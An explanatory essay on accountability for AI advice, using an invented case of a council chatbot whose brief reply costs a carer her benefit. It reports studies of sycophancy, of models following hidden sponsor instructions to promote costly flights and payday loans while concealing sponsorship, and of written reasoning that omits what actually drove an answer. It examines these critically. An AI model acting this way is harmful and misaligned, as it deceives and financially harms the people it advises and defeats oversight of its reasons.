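# How AI guidance can be made accountable to the people it guides

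## What AI guidance is and what accountability requires

AI guidance is advice that an AI system gives a person about what to do or believe in their own situation. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude whether a rash needs a doctor, how to deal with a debt, or whether to leave a job or a partner. Councils, tax offices and firms also run assistants on their websites, where people more often ask about a bill, a form or an entitlement. The guided person is the person who receives the advice. The provider is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the deployer is the organisation that offers the advice under its own name. One company can be both provider and deployer.

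An actor is accountable to someone when it must explain its conduct to them and they can question it, judge it and bring about consequences. It is often unclear whether anyone is accountable in this way to the person being guided, partly because guidance falls between information and decisions and differs from both.

### Information, guidance and decisions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) separates guidance from information. In its example, the Boston Marathon qualifying times are information because they are the same for everyone who asks, while a training plan that fits one runner's goals and fitness is guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a conversation only if someone asks what they specifically should do in their personal life.

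An invented example makes the distinction easier to hold on to. A carer earns 190 a week and receives a benefit of 80, so she lives on 270. The benefit stops entirely if her earnings go above 200. Her employer offers extra work that would raise her pay to 210, and she asks her council's assistant whether to accept. The assistant has stored two facts from earlier conversations: she prefers short answers, and she finds money stressful. It replies, "Yes, take it." If she does, her pay goes up by 20, the benefit of 80 disappears, and her weekly income falls from 270 to 210. (Pay of exactly 200 would have left her with 280. Above that limit she is worse off than now until her pay passes 270.)

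Her question called for guidance, whereas asking for the earnings limit would have been a request for information. The benefits office makes a decision later, when it ends the payment. That decision correctly applies the rule as it stands, so an appeal would fail. The mistake happened weeks earlier, in a three-word reply that had no legal effect.

This is why rights over decisions often do not cover guidance. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Parliament revised the UK's rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Those rules concern decisions made about people, but the carer made her own decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which a model predicts, a planner recommends, a human adopts the recommendation and a tool carries it out. According to the paper, the law places liability at the point of decisive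 reliance and does not address the stages before and after it. The carer both relied on the guidance and lost the money.

One can defend that result on the grounds that the carer is an adult, the assistant forced nothing on her, and she could have looked up the rule. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) responds to this defence, which it finds among users and designers who describe language models as "just tools" and hold that the user "ultimately decides". It argues that advice still shifts decisions, especially under uncertainty, and that people who follow it often feel that the system or its designers bear part of the responsibility. The guided person is then somewhere between a decision-maker and a consumer of advice. The strength of the defence depends largely on whether people treat chatbots' advice as something they are free to reject, and there is now some evidence on that.

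Real government guidance has problems similar to the benefit trap. *Automated Agencies*, by the legal scholars Blank and Osofsky, describes US federal agencies that answer millions of questions a year about the law through chatbots and similar tools. Their research began with ordinary tax publications, forms and lists of frequent questions. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, they noticed that these materials often simplified standards and played down exceptions, so some taxpayers gave up deductions they could have claimed. Taxpayers also cannot hold the agency to the simplified version. Gizmodo, drawing on Osofsky's work, reports that if a chatbot tells someone an expense is deductible and the Internal Revenue Service disagrees, the Service wins. The chatbots she studied in 2022 did not use generative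 AI. A system that does can also fit the simplification to the person, as when a stored preference for short answers leads it to omit the one exception that mattered.

### How often people ask for guidance

Most of the usage figures come from the providers, who hold the conversations. The earlier baseline comes from Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. By July 2025, some 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and used language models to classify them, so no human read the text. They excluded minors, logged-out users, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. "Practical Guidance" made up about 29% of use and held steady over the year. In a separate classification by intent, 49% of messages were "Asking", which covers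 any request for information or advice that could help the user decide something. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

The 29% overstates guidance in the sense meant here, since 36% of it is tutoring and another 30% is general how-to advice. Anthropic's study measures this kind of guidance more closely. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and used a classifier to find those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. About 38,000, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Some involved serious matters such as medication doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt, and some people told Claude that they had turned to it because they could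 not reach or afford a professional.

Anthropic then measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. It appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations make up about an eighth of the total and, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor on relationship questions in a stress test, but says it cannot attribute the drop to the new training data.

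The 9% figure has several limitations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users do not represent the population and that transcripts do not show what anyone did afterwards. The grader was itself a Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of the results by hand. More importantly for the carer, the grader assessed willingness to push back, steadiness when challenged, measured praise and frankness, none of which establishes that the advice was right or complete. "Yes, take it" contains no flattery and might well have passed. The 9% is therefore not an error rate, and a model that is rarely sycophantic could still give a great deal of bad advice.

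Researchers have tested the accuracy of AI guidance, but on set questions. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to each of six tools and got some inaccurate, unclear and risky answers, as it reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. In a randomised trial at Oxford, researchers gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and a course of action, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Oxford's Medical Sciences Division reports that the answers people got from language models could be inaccurate, inconsistent and potentially dangerous. Neither exercise can show how often guidance goes wrong in ordinary use.

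*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. It rated each conversation for its potential to leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were concentrated in the personal topics that make up guidance. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

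A language model made these ratings of potential, and more than 95% of them fell within one severity level of a human's. A risky conversation need not harm anybody, but Sharma and colleagues did find some users who sent messages Claude had drafted and came back with regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had already acted this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably a lower bound, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

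Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval than average. Thumbs-up ratings alone are therefore not enough to check an assistant's advice.

### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

The best evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships. Across these groups, the researchers varied how cautious the model was told to be, how actionable its advice should be, and whether it had personal details about the participant. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6%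 of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

The hobby figure suggests that a good part of the 75.6% reflects a general readiness to follow a chatbot's suggestions, or at least to report having followed them. But two other results count against the idea that people are wary of such advice. More than 60% of people still followed advice that the researchers' automated graders rated as high-stakes, and the researchers found no reliable link between stakes and compliance. Giving the model personal details also raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small effect, though the researchers suspect that months of stored conversations could produce a larger one.

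Right after the conversation, people in the UK trial's advice groups had lower well-being than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so the content of the personal advice may have had little to do with it. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants were happier after chatting with a bot about emotional topics than after writing a journal. The two studies' results are reasonably consistent, because the journal experiment measured mood in the moment and compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while everyone in the UK trial talked to a chatbot.

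Participants in the trial had one session and reported their own behaviour. The researchers had told them to treat the advice with caution, and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before it reached them. A well-being score also cannot show whether someone took a job that cost them money. The finding therefore supports the limited claim that people act on this advice at high rates without evident adjustment for the stakes, but it provides little evidence about whether the advice was good.

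Repeated use seems to have a similar effect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The first group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, the second's received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile from a survey. People in all three groups became more willing to take the advice over the sessions, although both personalised groups started out less willing than the first. People in the first two groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those in the survey group did not. The effects are modest, and since every participant used a chatbot, the study cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of spending five days answering questions about one's relationships. Personalisation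 also did not make people accept more plainly impossible suggestions, which suggests they were still judging the advice.

People who check AI advice could still protect themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models or asked other users to comment on the advice. Most did not report verifying it before they acted, though some may have checked without mentioning it. Even so, these studies seem to weaken the defence that the user ultimately decides. The user is the one who acts, but the defence assumes more scrutiny than many guided people seem to apply.

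### Bovens's account of accountability

Organisations like to call themselves accountable, so a strict definition is valuable. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens wanted a definition strict enough to settle whether a given European agency is accountable. His definition requires an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* arranges the same elements in three steps: explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences. Each element is harder to find in the carer's case than it first appears.

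The actor has to be a person or an organisation behind the assistant, because software cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Several had a part in the reply. The provider trained the model, the council chose it and perhaps instructed it to be brief, and some office was supposed to keep the benefit rules up to date. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He sets out four ways to deal with it: hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any one member on behalf of all, or each member for their own contribution. For a chatbot's reply, the organisation as a whole is the most practical target, because the forum then need not work out whose instruction or omission produced the three words.

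The forum can be a single person or a body such as a court or an ombudsman. It cannot start without the facts, so the carer is a poor candidate. She asked because she does not know about the earnings limit, and until the benefit stops she has no idea that there is anything to question.

If the carer asks the assistant why it said yes, it will generate a reason, but that is only more output from the same system. The council still has not explained what the assistant had on record about her benefit, why the rule was missing from the answer, or why the reply was so short. A public web page about how the assistant works would not fill that gap. Bovens is firm that transparency falls short of accountability, because publishing something does not mean that any particular forum will scrutinise it. The carer can also question the assistant all evening without reaching anyone obliged to answer.

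Judgement requires somebody with the standing to find that the reply was wrong. Consequences are the element people most often leave out, but Bovens treats them as essential. He writes that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the broader word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who often cannot punish but still secure redress. For the carer, consequences might mean compensation, or a corrected answer for everyone else near the earnings limit. In the example as it stands, the only consequence is that the error costs her 60 a week.

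Bovens wrote about public officials, and his account needs two adjustments to apply to AI guidance. Private providers do not answer to voters, so AI guidance has to rely more on legal and professional accountability. Bovens also defines accountability as explaining conduct after the fact, so telling the carer about the earnings limit before she accepts the work does not count. An account of AI guidance should still include such advance notice, partly because it gives her the facts she would need to question anything later, and partly because, as Bovens points out, actors who expect to be judged tend to adjust their conduct beforehand.

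### The comparison with doctors and lawyers

Human advisers have the same kind of influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of doctors, who control access to prescription drugs and shape what patients understand about their own health. By the researchers' measure, this relationship has plenty of potential to disempower patients. Medicine has responded with ethics training and principles such as respect for the patient's autonomy.

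Doctors and solicitors need a licence, which the body that grants it can take away. They owe the patient or client a duty of care and must keep what they hear confidential. A patient with doubts can get a second opinion from another doctor who is under the same duties. When something goes wrong, there is a body that hears complaints. Medicine also has a disciplinary tribunal that, in Bovens's description, tries to establish exactly how far the individual physician fell short of professional standards. The tribunal meets his whole definition of accountability, because a named actor answers to an expert forum and faces consequences that can end a career.

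A general chatbot has no professional licence that a regulator could revoke. The company behind it holds the user's conversations under terms that the company wrote. OpenAI's usage study excluded people who had *opted out* of sharing their messages for training, which suggests that sharing is the default. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, and its maker owes the user no professional duty either. Someone who uses a regulated solicitor has professional oversight and an established complaints process, but someone who uses an AI legal tool directly "may have none of that", according to *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* by the Legal Services Board, the oversight regulator for legal services in England and Wales. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also found significant gaps in UK law in all four scenarios it examined involving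 AI assistants, one of which concerned loss of income or entitlements, as Tech Policy Press reports.

The comparison makes the professions look slightly better than they should, because their safeguards cost money. The people in Anthropic's sample who could not afford a professional may have had only a friend, or nobody, to ask instead of Claude, and friends have no licence or complaints procedure either. It would be wrong to demand so much of AI guidance that these people lose it. But a friend does not advise thousands of strangers at once or speak on behalf of a council. Consumers also seem to want more than low prices. The Legal Services Board found that 64% expected AI to make legal services more affordable, but consumers also named five protections they would not trade away: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, no consequential action without their informed consent, human oversight at all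 times, redress for harm, and protection of their safety and personal information.

### Seven conditions to test on the carer's case

The carer's exchange with the council is small enough to examine one piece at a time. It raises seven possible conditions on AI guidance:

- Proportionate disclosure: the assistant tells her what could change her decision, in an amount that fits the 60 a week at stake.
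- Limits on what she must reveal: she can get a usable answer without handing over more about her household, health and finances than the question needs.
- A memory notice: the reply comes with a statement that stored facts about her shaped it, and how.
- Refusal of personalisation: she can turn it off and still use the service.
- Contestation: she can challenge "Yes, take it" and obtain reconsideration, reasons and, if she is right, a remedy.
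- Access to a human: she can reach one during the conversation, or afterwards have someone with the authority to correct the advice review it.
- An institution that answers for the result: the council, the provider or some other body has to explain the reply and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

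## What the system should tell people about its advice

The assistant told the carer only "Yes, take it." It could have added that it is an AI, who runs it, which rule the advice relied on, how certain it was, what it had not considered, and whether anyone stood to gain if she agreed. It could also have described its neural network. A reply containing all of this would be honest, but she might well stop reading before she reached the earnings limit, so the council has to choose what to include.

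### A test of proportion

A reasonable test is that an assistant should disclose an item if it could plausibly change the person's decision and the loss avoided outweighs the attention it costs. In symbols, the assistant should disclose when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the item moves the person from a worse choice to a better one, L is the loss she then avoids, and c is the cost to her of reading it.

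The earnings limit passes easily. Accepting the work costs the carer 60 a week, or 3,120 over a year. Even if telling her about the limit has only a one-in-ten chance of changing her mind, perhaps because most people who ask already know about it, the sentence is worth 312 a year to her on average and takes a few seconds to read. A description of the model's architecture fails because it gives her no reason to answer her employer differently, so p is close to zero.

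An answer can pass the test and still be short. The assistant could have met her preference for short answers by saying, in about 20 words, that pay of 210 would end her benefit and leave her 60 a week worse off, while pay up to 200 is safe.

The burden on the user's attention depends on what else is in the reply. Each extra sentence makes her less likely to read the others, so the items with the most at stake should come first. Only her own losses and attention count, so a company that would lose a sale by revealing a commission cannot add the lost sale to c.

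Estimating p and L is harder, because the assistant may lack the facts. If it did not know that the carer receives a benefit, it could not know that 60 a week was at stake. It could still say that it had not checked the effect on any benefits, and that some benefits stop above an earnings limit. This takes people without benefits only a moment to read, and it tells someone near a limit what to check. Leaving out information that matters without saying that anything is missing is silent omission. It is worse than an acknowledged gap because the person has no cue to look further.

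The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar approach in *The principles to follow*. It calls for explanations that are truthful, meaningful, suitably presented and given at the right time, and it rejects a single format for every context. The ICO wrote this for decisions made with AI, where an explanation can still be useful afterwards because the person may be able to contest the decision. An explanation of advice should nearly always come before the person acts.

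### Saying that the adviser is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes one of these disclosures a legal duty. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. It took effect on 2 August 2026, a date the EU's 2026 amendments left unchanged. The amendments gave extra time only to systems already on the market, and only for the article's separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form.

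Article 50 also covers deepfakes and emotion recognition, but it does not require an adviser to reveal what its advice rests on, how uncertain it is, what it leaves out or who profits from it. An assistant run by a city in the EU could introduce itself as an AI, reply "Yes, take it" and comply. (Hidden advertising may still break EU consumer law, under which concealing commercial intent can be a misleading practice.)

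Most people who use a chatbot already know what it is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed a public policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice first, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and a third saw a disclosure of its intent to persuade. In the group without a notice, 98% still knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so very few people could have learned anything new from the label. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did make it less persuasive.

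About 98% of the people who saw the AI label remembered it, and 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure remembered that. But almost 30% of the people who were shown no notice also reported seeing an AI label. Recall is therefore a poor measure of whether a disclosure worked, and a deployer that surveys users about a label could easily overestimate how many noticed it.

The AI label has a small downside but still seems worthwhile in some settings. A council's chat window may connect people to software in the evening and to staff during the day, and a synthetic voice on the telephone may be hard to recognise. The label matters most when someone would rely on the answer differently if they knew no officer had checked it.

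Disclosure can also lower trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. Lower trust can be useful, since the carer would have done better to trust "Yes, take it" less. But a label that lowers trust in every answer equally does not help her tell that reply from a correct one, and it could put her off good advice.

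Naming the organisation behind the assistant is more useful to her in practice, because she then knows whom to question. If the council's name is on the page but a contractor runs the service and writes its instructions, the disclosure should name both.

### Advertising and commercial ties

Advertising in AI assistants has grown quickly. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October, the company reported that it had ads in 89 countries and had had more than 100,000 advertisers to date (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

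Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the official documents of six services as of May. The table combines its findings with later reports, including *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026), on Google's conversational search.

| Service | Position on advertising |
|---|---|
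| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans, none on the other plans |
| Google AI Mode | Labelled ads alongside results, and on follow-up questions in the US |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above and below the overview, and within it in some markets |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation in a session |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but chats may shape ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
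| Perplexity | Has experimented with ads in the US, but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

These positions can change within months. In March 2026 Google said it showed no ads to people who had connected their personal apps to AI Mode. By October it was testing ads with them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Reports also conflict about ads in Google's Gemini app. An AFP report in The Standard, *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*, says Google is considering them, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* notes that Google has twice said it has no such plans. Someone who read a company's policy in spring could be wrong about it by autumn, which is a good reason to disclose a commercial interest beside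 the advice it might affect.

OpenAI says its ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. *Ads in ChatGPT*, a company help page, says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter or rank responses, and that ChatGPT cannot see an ad by default. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. The page does not name debt or benefits among these topics, although its list may not be exhaustive, and some financial firms may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Someone asking how to cover the rent might therefore see a labelled ad for credit below the answer.

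Labels work less well when the commercial interest affects the answer itself. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence: naming a product, framing the information, redirecting what the person does next, and shaping their preferences over time. They define commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context of the conversation (here not the cost of attention) and π is the commercial intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor. The first term is the probability that the system recommends the product with the intervention in place, and the second is the probability without it.

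Suppose the contractor behind the carer's council assistant earns a fee whenever somebody accepts extra hours. The assistant advises 70 out of 100 similar carers to accept when it has fee-related instructions and 50 when it doesn't, so the instructions have an influence of 20 percentage points. The carer sees only one reply, which has no product in it to label, and she cannot tell whether the fee changed the advice. She can use a plain statement that the contractor earns money if she accepts. An auditor who can run both versions should measure the size of the influence.

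(Public money can create an interest too. If the council funds her benefit, it saves 80 a week when she crosses the limit. Nothing suggests that this affected the reply, but an adviser with no sales to make may still gain from bad advice.)

Models follow commercial instructions, at least in tests. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to repeat an earlier study by Wu and colleagues. A system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, told each model that it worked for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for help getting to Mumbai, the model could offer two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 and another for $500–700. The ten open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

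In another test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those trials they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe financial distress. The open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

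The payday figure may be too high, because the researchers counted replies containing certain names and phrases, so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated this error rate at below 2%. But even if they found no errors in a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The promotion rate would still be high after correcting for that. The experiments show that if a company instructed its assistant this way, the models tested would often comply, and the user might never find out. They do not show that any company currently does so.

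Asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table first cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% among the open-weight models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. People must know to ask for the table, but an operator acting in good faith could provide it by default. A table of the carer's weekly income at different levels of pay would also help her by showing the drop above 200, provided the assistant had the benefit rule.

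Disclosing sponsorship protects people less than it might appear to. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 2,012 participants and five models, which found that chatbots could be highly effective at promoting sponsored products. In one condition, participants saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label throughout. The paper concludes that such disclosure appears insufficient, and suggests this is because people noticed the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

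This result is compatible with the policy experiment, where disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. A disclosure can reduce an effect and still leave much of it in place. The tasks also differed, and people may defend a political opinion more readily than a preference between two products. So the carer should hear about the contractor's fee, but the council should not assume that telling her makes the fee harmless. It would be better to use a contractor that earns the same whatever she decides.

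Newer products will make the commercial interest harder to identify. Businesses in the US can now publish agents in ChatGPT that represent their brand and carry a separate label. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that the free version and the paid advertisement use the same underlying agent. A "Sponsored" label alone would describe how the shopper reached the agent, but it is more important for the shopper to know that both versions work for the seller.

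OpenAI's assistant "dots" makes unprompted suggestions and can make purchases. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company may put ads in it, though OpenAI says it does not use information from dots to target ads. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Digiday that if OpenAI sells placements there, it should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad shown to an agent. That seems right, because the user may see only the final suggestion, not the ad that influenced it.

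### Evidence, uncertainty and general warnings

The most familiar disclosure about uncertainty is a line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes. People seem to know this already. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income, for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

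The researchers also asked an open-ended question about whether people check the output, and why. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some check because the subject is important or a mistake would embarrass them at work. Others do not bother because the task is trivial, they have come to trust the system, or checking defeats the purpose of using it. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources.

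That 75% is probably too optimistic for personal advice. Respondents were describing their own habits in a survey about AI, and their answers covered every kind of use. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit would not have helped the carer, because "Yes, take it" looks sensible to someone who has never heard of the limit.

In another part of the survey, respondents highlighted phrases they liked or found helpful and phrases they didn't. "Verify the results" received about four positive marks for every negative one. Vague statements that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate did consistently worse. Some people wanted more detail on how to check, and Kelley and colleagues recommend clear instructions instead of repeated general warnings. For example, the system might suggest that the carer look up the earnings limit in her benefit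 letter before she speaks to her employer.

However, popularity alone is a poor criterion. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving" and "rigorous testing", and the researchers, several of whom work at Google, advise companies to describe how their models improve. These phrases fail the test of proportion because they give the carer no way to tell whether this answer is right, yet might encourage her to trust it. The survey measured which wording people preferred but did not test whether any of it led them to make better decisions.

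A related problem is that medical disclaimers have become rarer in AI answers. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to successive language models and counted the answers that included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model cannot replace a doctor. The share fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to just under 1% for those from 2025.

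Models should not go back to adding the same disclaimer to every answer. If it appears with advice on both a blister and chest pain, it doesn't help people tell which one needs a doctor, and they learn to skip it. But when only 1% of answers carry a disclaimer, hardly any of the dangerous ones include a warning. It would be more useful to measure how often a model gives a specific warning when the case calls for one, which can't be determined from a count of disclaimers across all questions.

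A general warning such as "Check important information" also shifts work to the person least able to do it. The carer has to find out which information is important, although the council wrote the rule or has easy access to it. Kelley and colleagues favour prompts to check, but are wary of placing too much of the burden on users. A warning is easier to justify when it covers something the assistant cannot find out, such as whether the carer's employer will keep offering the extra hours.

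The evidence behind an answer is easier to disclose well. The assistant can state the rule, link to its source page, and give the page's date and the pay figure it used. If the limit rose last month, or her pay is really 185, she can spot the mistake. When the assistant is uncertain, it should name the missing fact and say how it would change the answer. "I don't know whether the limit applies before or after tax" is more useful than "I may be wrong" because it gives her a question to ask the benefits office.

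### Reasons written by the model

An assistant can also produce an explanation of its advice, which the carer might reasonably take for the evidence behind the answer. In its guidance on decisions, the ICO wants organisations to explain which inputs played a significant role in a result. A language model's own explanation does not reliably identify those inputs, because a plausible reason can differ from what produced the answer.

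In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by inserting hints about the correct answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but a reader cannot tell whether any single explanation is complete.

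When Maier and colleagues were setting up their flight experiments, their first attempt suggested that models concealed sponsorship only 3% of the time, whereas the original study had found about 96%. The automated grader had been reading the models' working notes, which included the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" because it was in the hidden instructions. Users would have seen only the replies, which didn't mention the sponsorship, so even faithful reasoning is of little use to people who receive only the finished answer.

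A council is safer disclosing what it can record independently of the model: the documents the system retrieved, the instructions it was given and the facts it received about the carer. Facts from earlier conversations need a separate notice. The council can also remove an instruction, run the question again several times and compare the answers. If the answers mention the earnings limit only when the instruction to be brief is removed, that is better evidence of why the original answer left it out than any explanation the assistant writes. If the assistant gives a reason, it should present it as an argument for the advice, which the carer can check, and not as a report of how it reached the answer.

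### How much to disclose

Some information should stay out of the reply even if it would help. Suppose the carer's partner also uses the assistant and has told it about his debts. Citing those debts as a reason for her to take the work would make the answer more informative, but it would betray him. It is better to keep his information out of her advice altogether, since otherwise the assistant must either expose him or hide part of the basis for its advice. The council can also withhold details of how it detects false claims, because publishing them would help people make such claims. This exception should be narrow. It cannot justify hiding the earnings limit or a contractor's fee, and an auditor can still inspect the security details withheld from the public.

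There is a serious case for disclosing much more than the test of proportion allows. The deployer applies the test, so a deployer with something to hide can decide that the information would not have changed anyone's mind. People's needs also differ. The model's version number means nothing to the carer, but a welfare adviser helping her might recognise from it that the system has a known fault with income thresholds. The carer can also hardly ask for information she doesn't know exists.

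These points justify making more information available, but not putting it all in the reply. The answer can contain the few items that might change her decision and link to a fuller record of the model version, sources, instructions and commercial ties. Most people will never open the record, but an adviser or an ombudsman might, and they are better placed to use it. The council could move inconvenient facts into the record and then claim to have disclosed them, so anything that might change her decision has to stay in the answer.

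A self-interested deployer requires a different remedy, which is to limit what it can choose. A regulator could require every assistant that advises on work or benefits to disclose any threshold it has information about that would reduce the person's income if crossed, and any payment that depends on what the person decides. The council would then have to let its assistant mention the earnings limit, even if it wanted short answers.

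## How much people should have to reveal to get advice

Advice that fits a person needs facts about that person. The council's assistant can warn the carer about how the earnings limit applies to her only if it knows that she receives the benefit and what she would earn. But each fact also gives whoever runs the assistant more power over her. A company that knows she is short of money knows which offers she would struggle to refuse, and if a council stores details of her relative's illness, they could leak.

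### A rule for questions

An assistant should ask a question only if the possible answers would lead to different advice. It should ask the carer how much she expects to earn, because she gains 10 a week if the extra work takes her pay to 200, loses 60 at 210 and gains 30 at 300. It doesn't need to ask for her relative's diagnosis, because the benefit stops at the same earnings limit whether the relative has dementia or has had a stroke.

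Decision theorists would call this the value of information:

value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

Suppose the assistant thinks that pay of 200 and pay of 210 are equally likely. Without asking, the best advice is to decline, which leaves her where she is, because "yes" would cost her 25 a week on average. If the assistant asks, it can say yes at 200 and no at 210, which gains her 5 a week on average. Asking about pay is therefore worth 5 a week compared with the best uninformed advice, and 30 compared with "Yes, take it". Asking about the diagnosis is worth nothing, because the answer wouldn't change the advice. The assistant should ask when the value of the question to her outweighs the downsides of answering, including the time it takes and the risk that someone misuses the answer.

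Even when a question passes, the assistant can often ask for less. The advice here depends only on whether her new pay would be 200 or less, between 200 and 270, or above 270, so she can choose a band without giving an exact wage or naming her employer. The assistant could also list the advice for all three bands and let her find her own, so that she reveals nothing. This works for a simple limit, but with half a dozen conditions that interact, she would have to work out for herself how they combine, which is the assistant's job.

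The assistant can ask directly whether somebody can cover the extra hours. It doesn't need the diagnosis for that, even if the diagnosis affects whether she can leave her relative alone for that long.

The rule also concerns whether the advice *should* differ. A language model might give more cautious advice when a case includes the word "dementia", even though nothing about the benefit has changed. The council can check for this before launch by running the same case with different answers to each question. If the advice changes for no good reason, the council should fix the assistant and still drop the question.

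### Why people tell chatbots more than the task needs

The boxes on a form show people roughly how much to write. "Tell me a bit about your situation" leaves the carer to guess what is relevant, and a conscientious person will mention the diagnosis and her partner's debts just in case. If the assistant then says that this sounds hard and asks how she is coping, she may well reply that she finds money stressful, which is one of the two facts it has stored about her. Each answer gives the assistant something to ask about next. People also probably find it harder to ignore a kind question than to leave a box blank.

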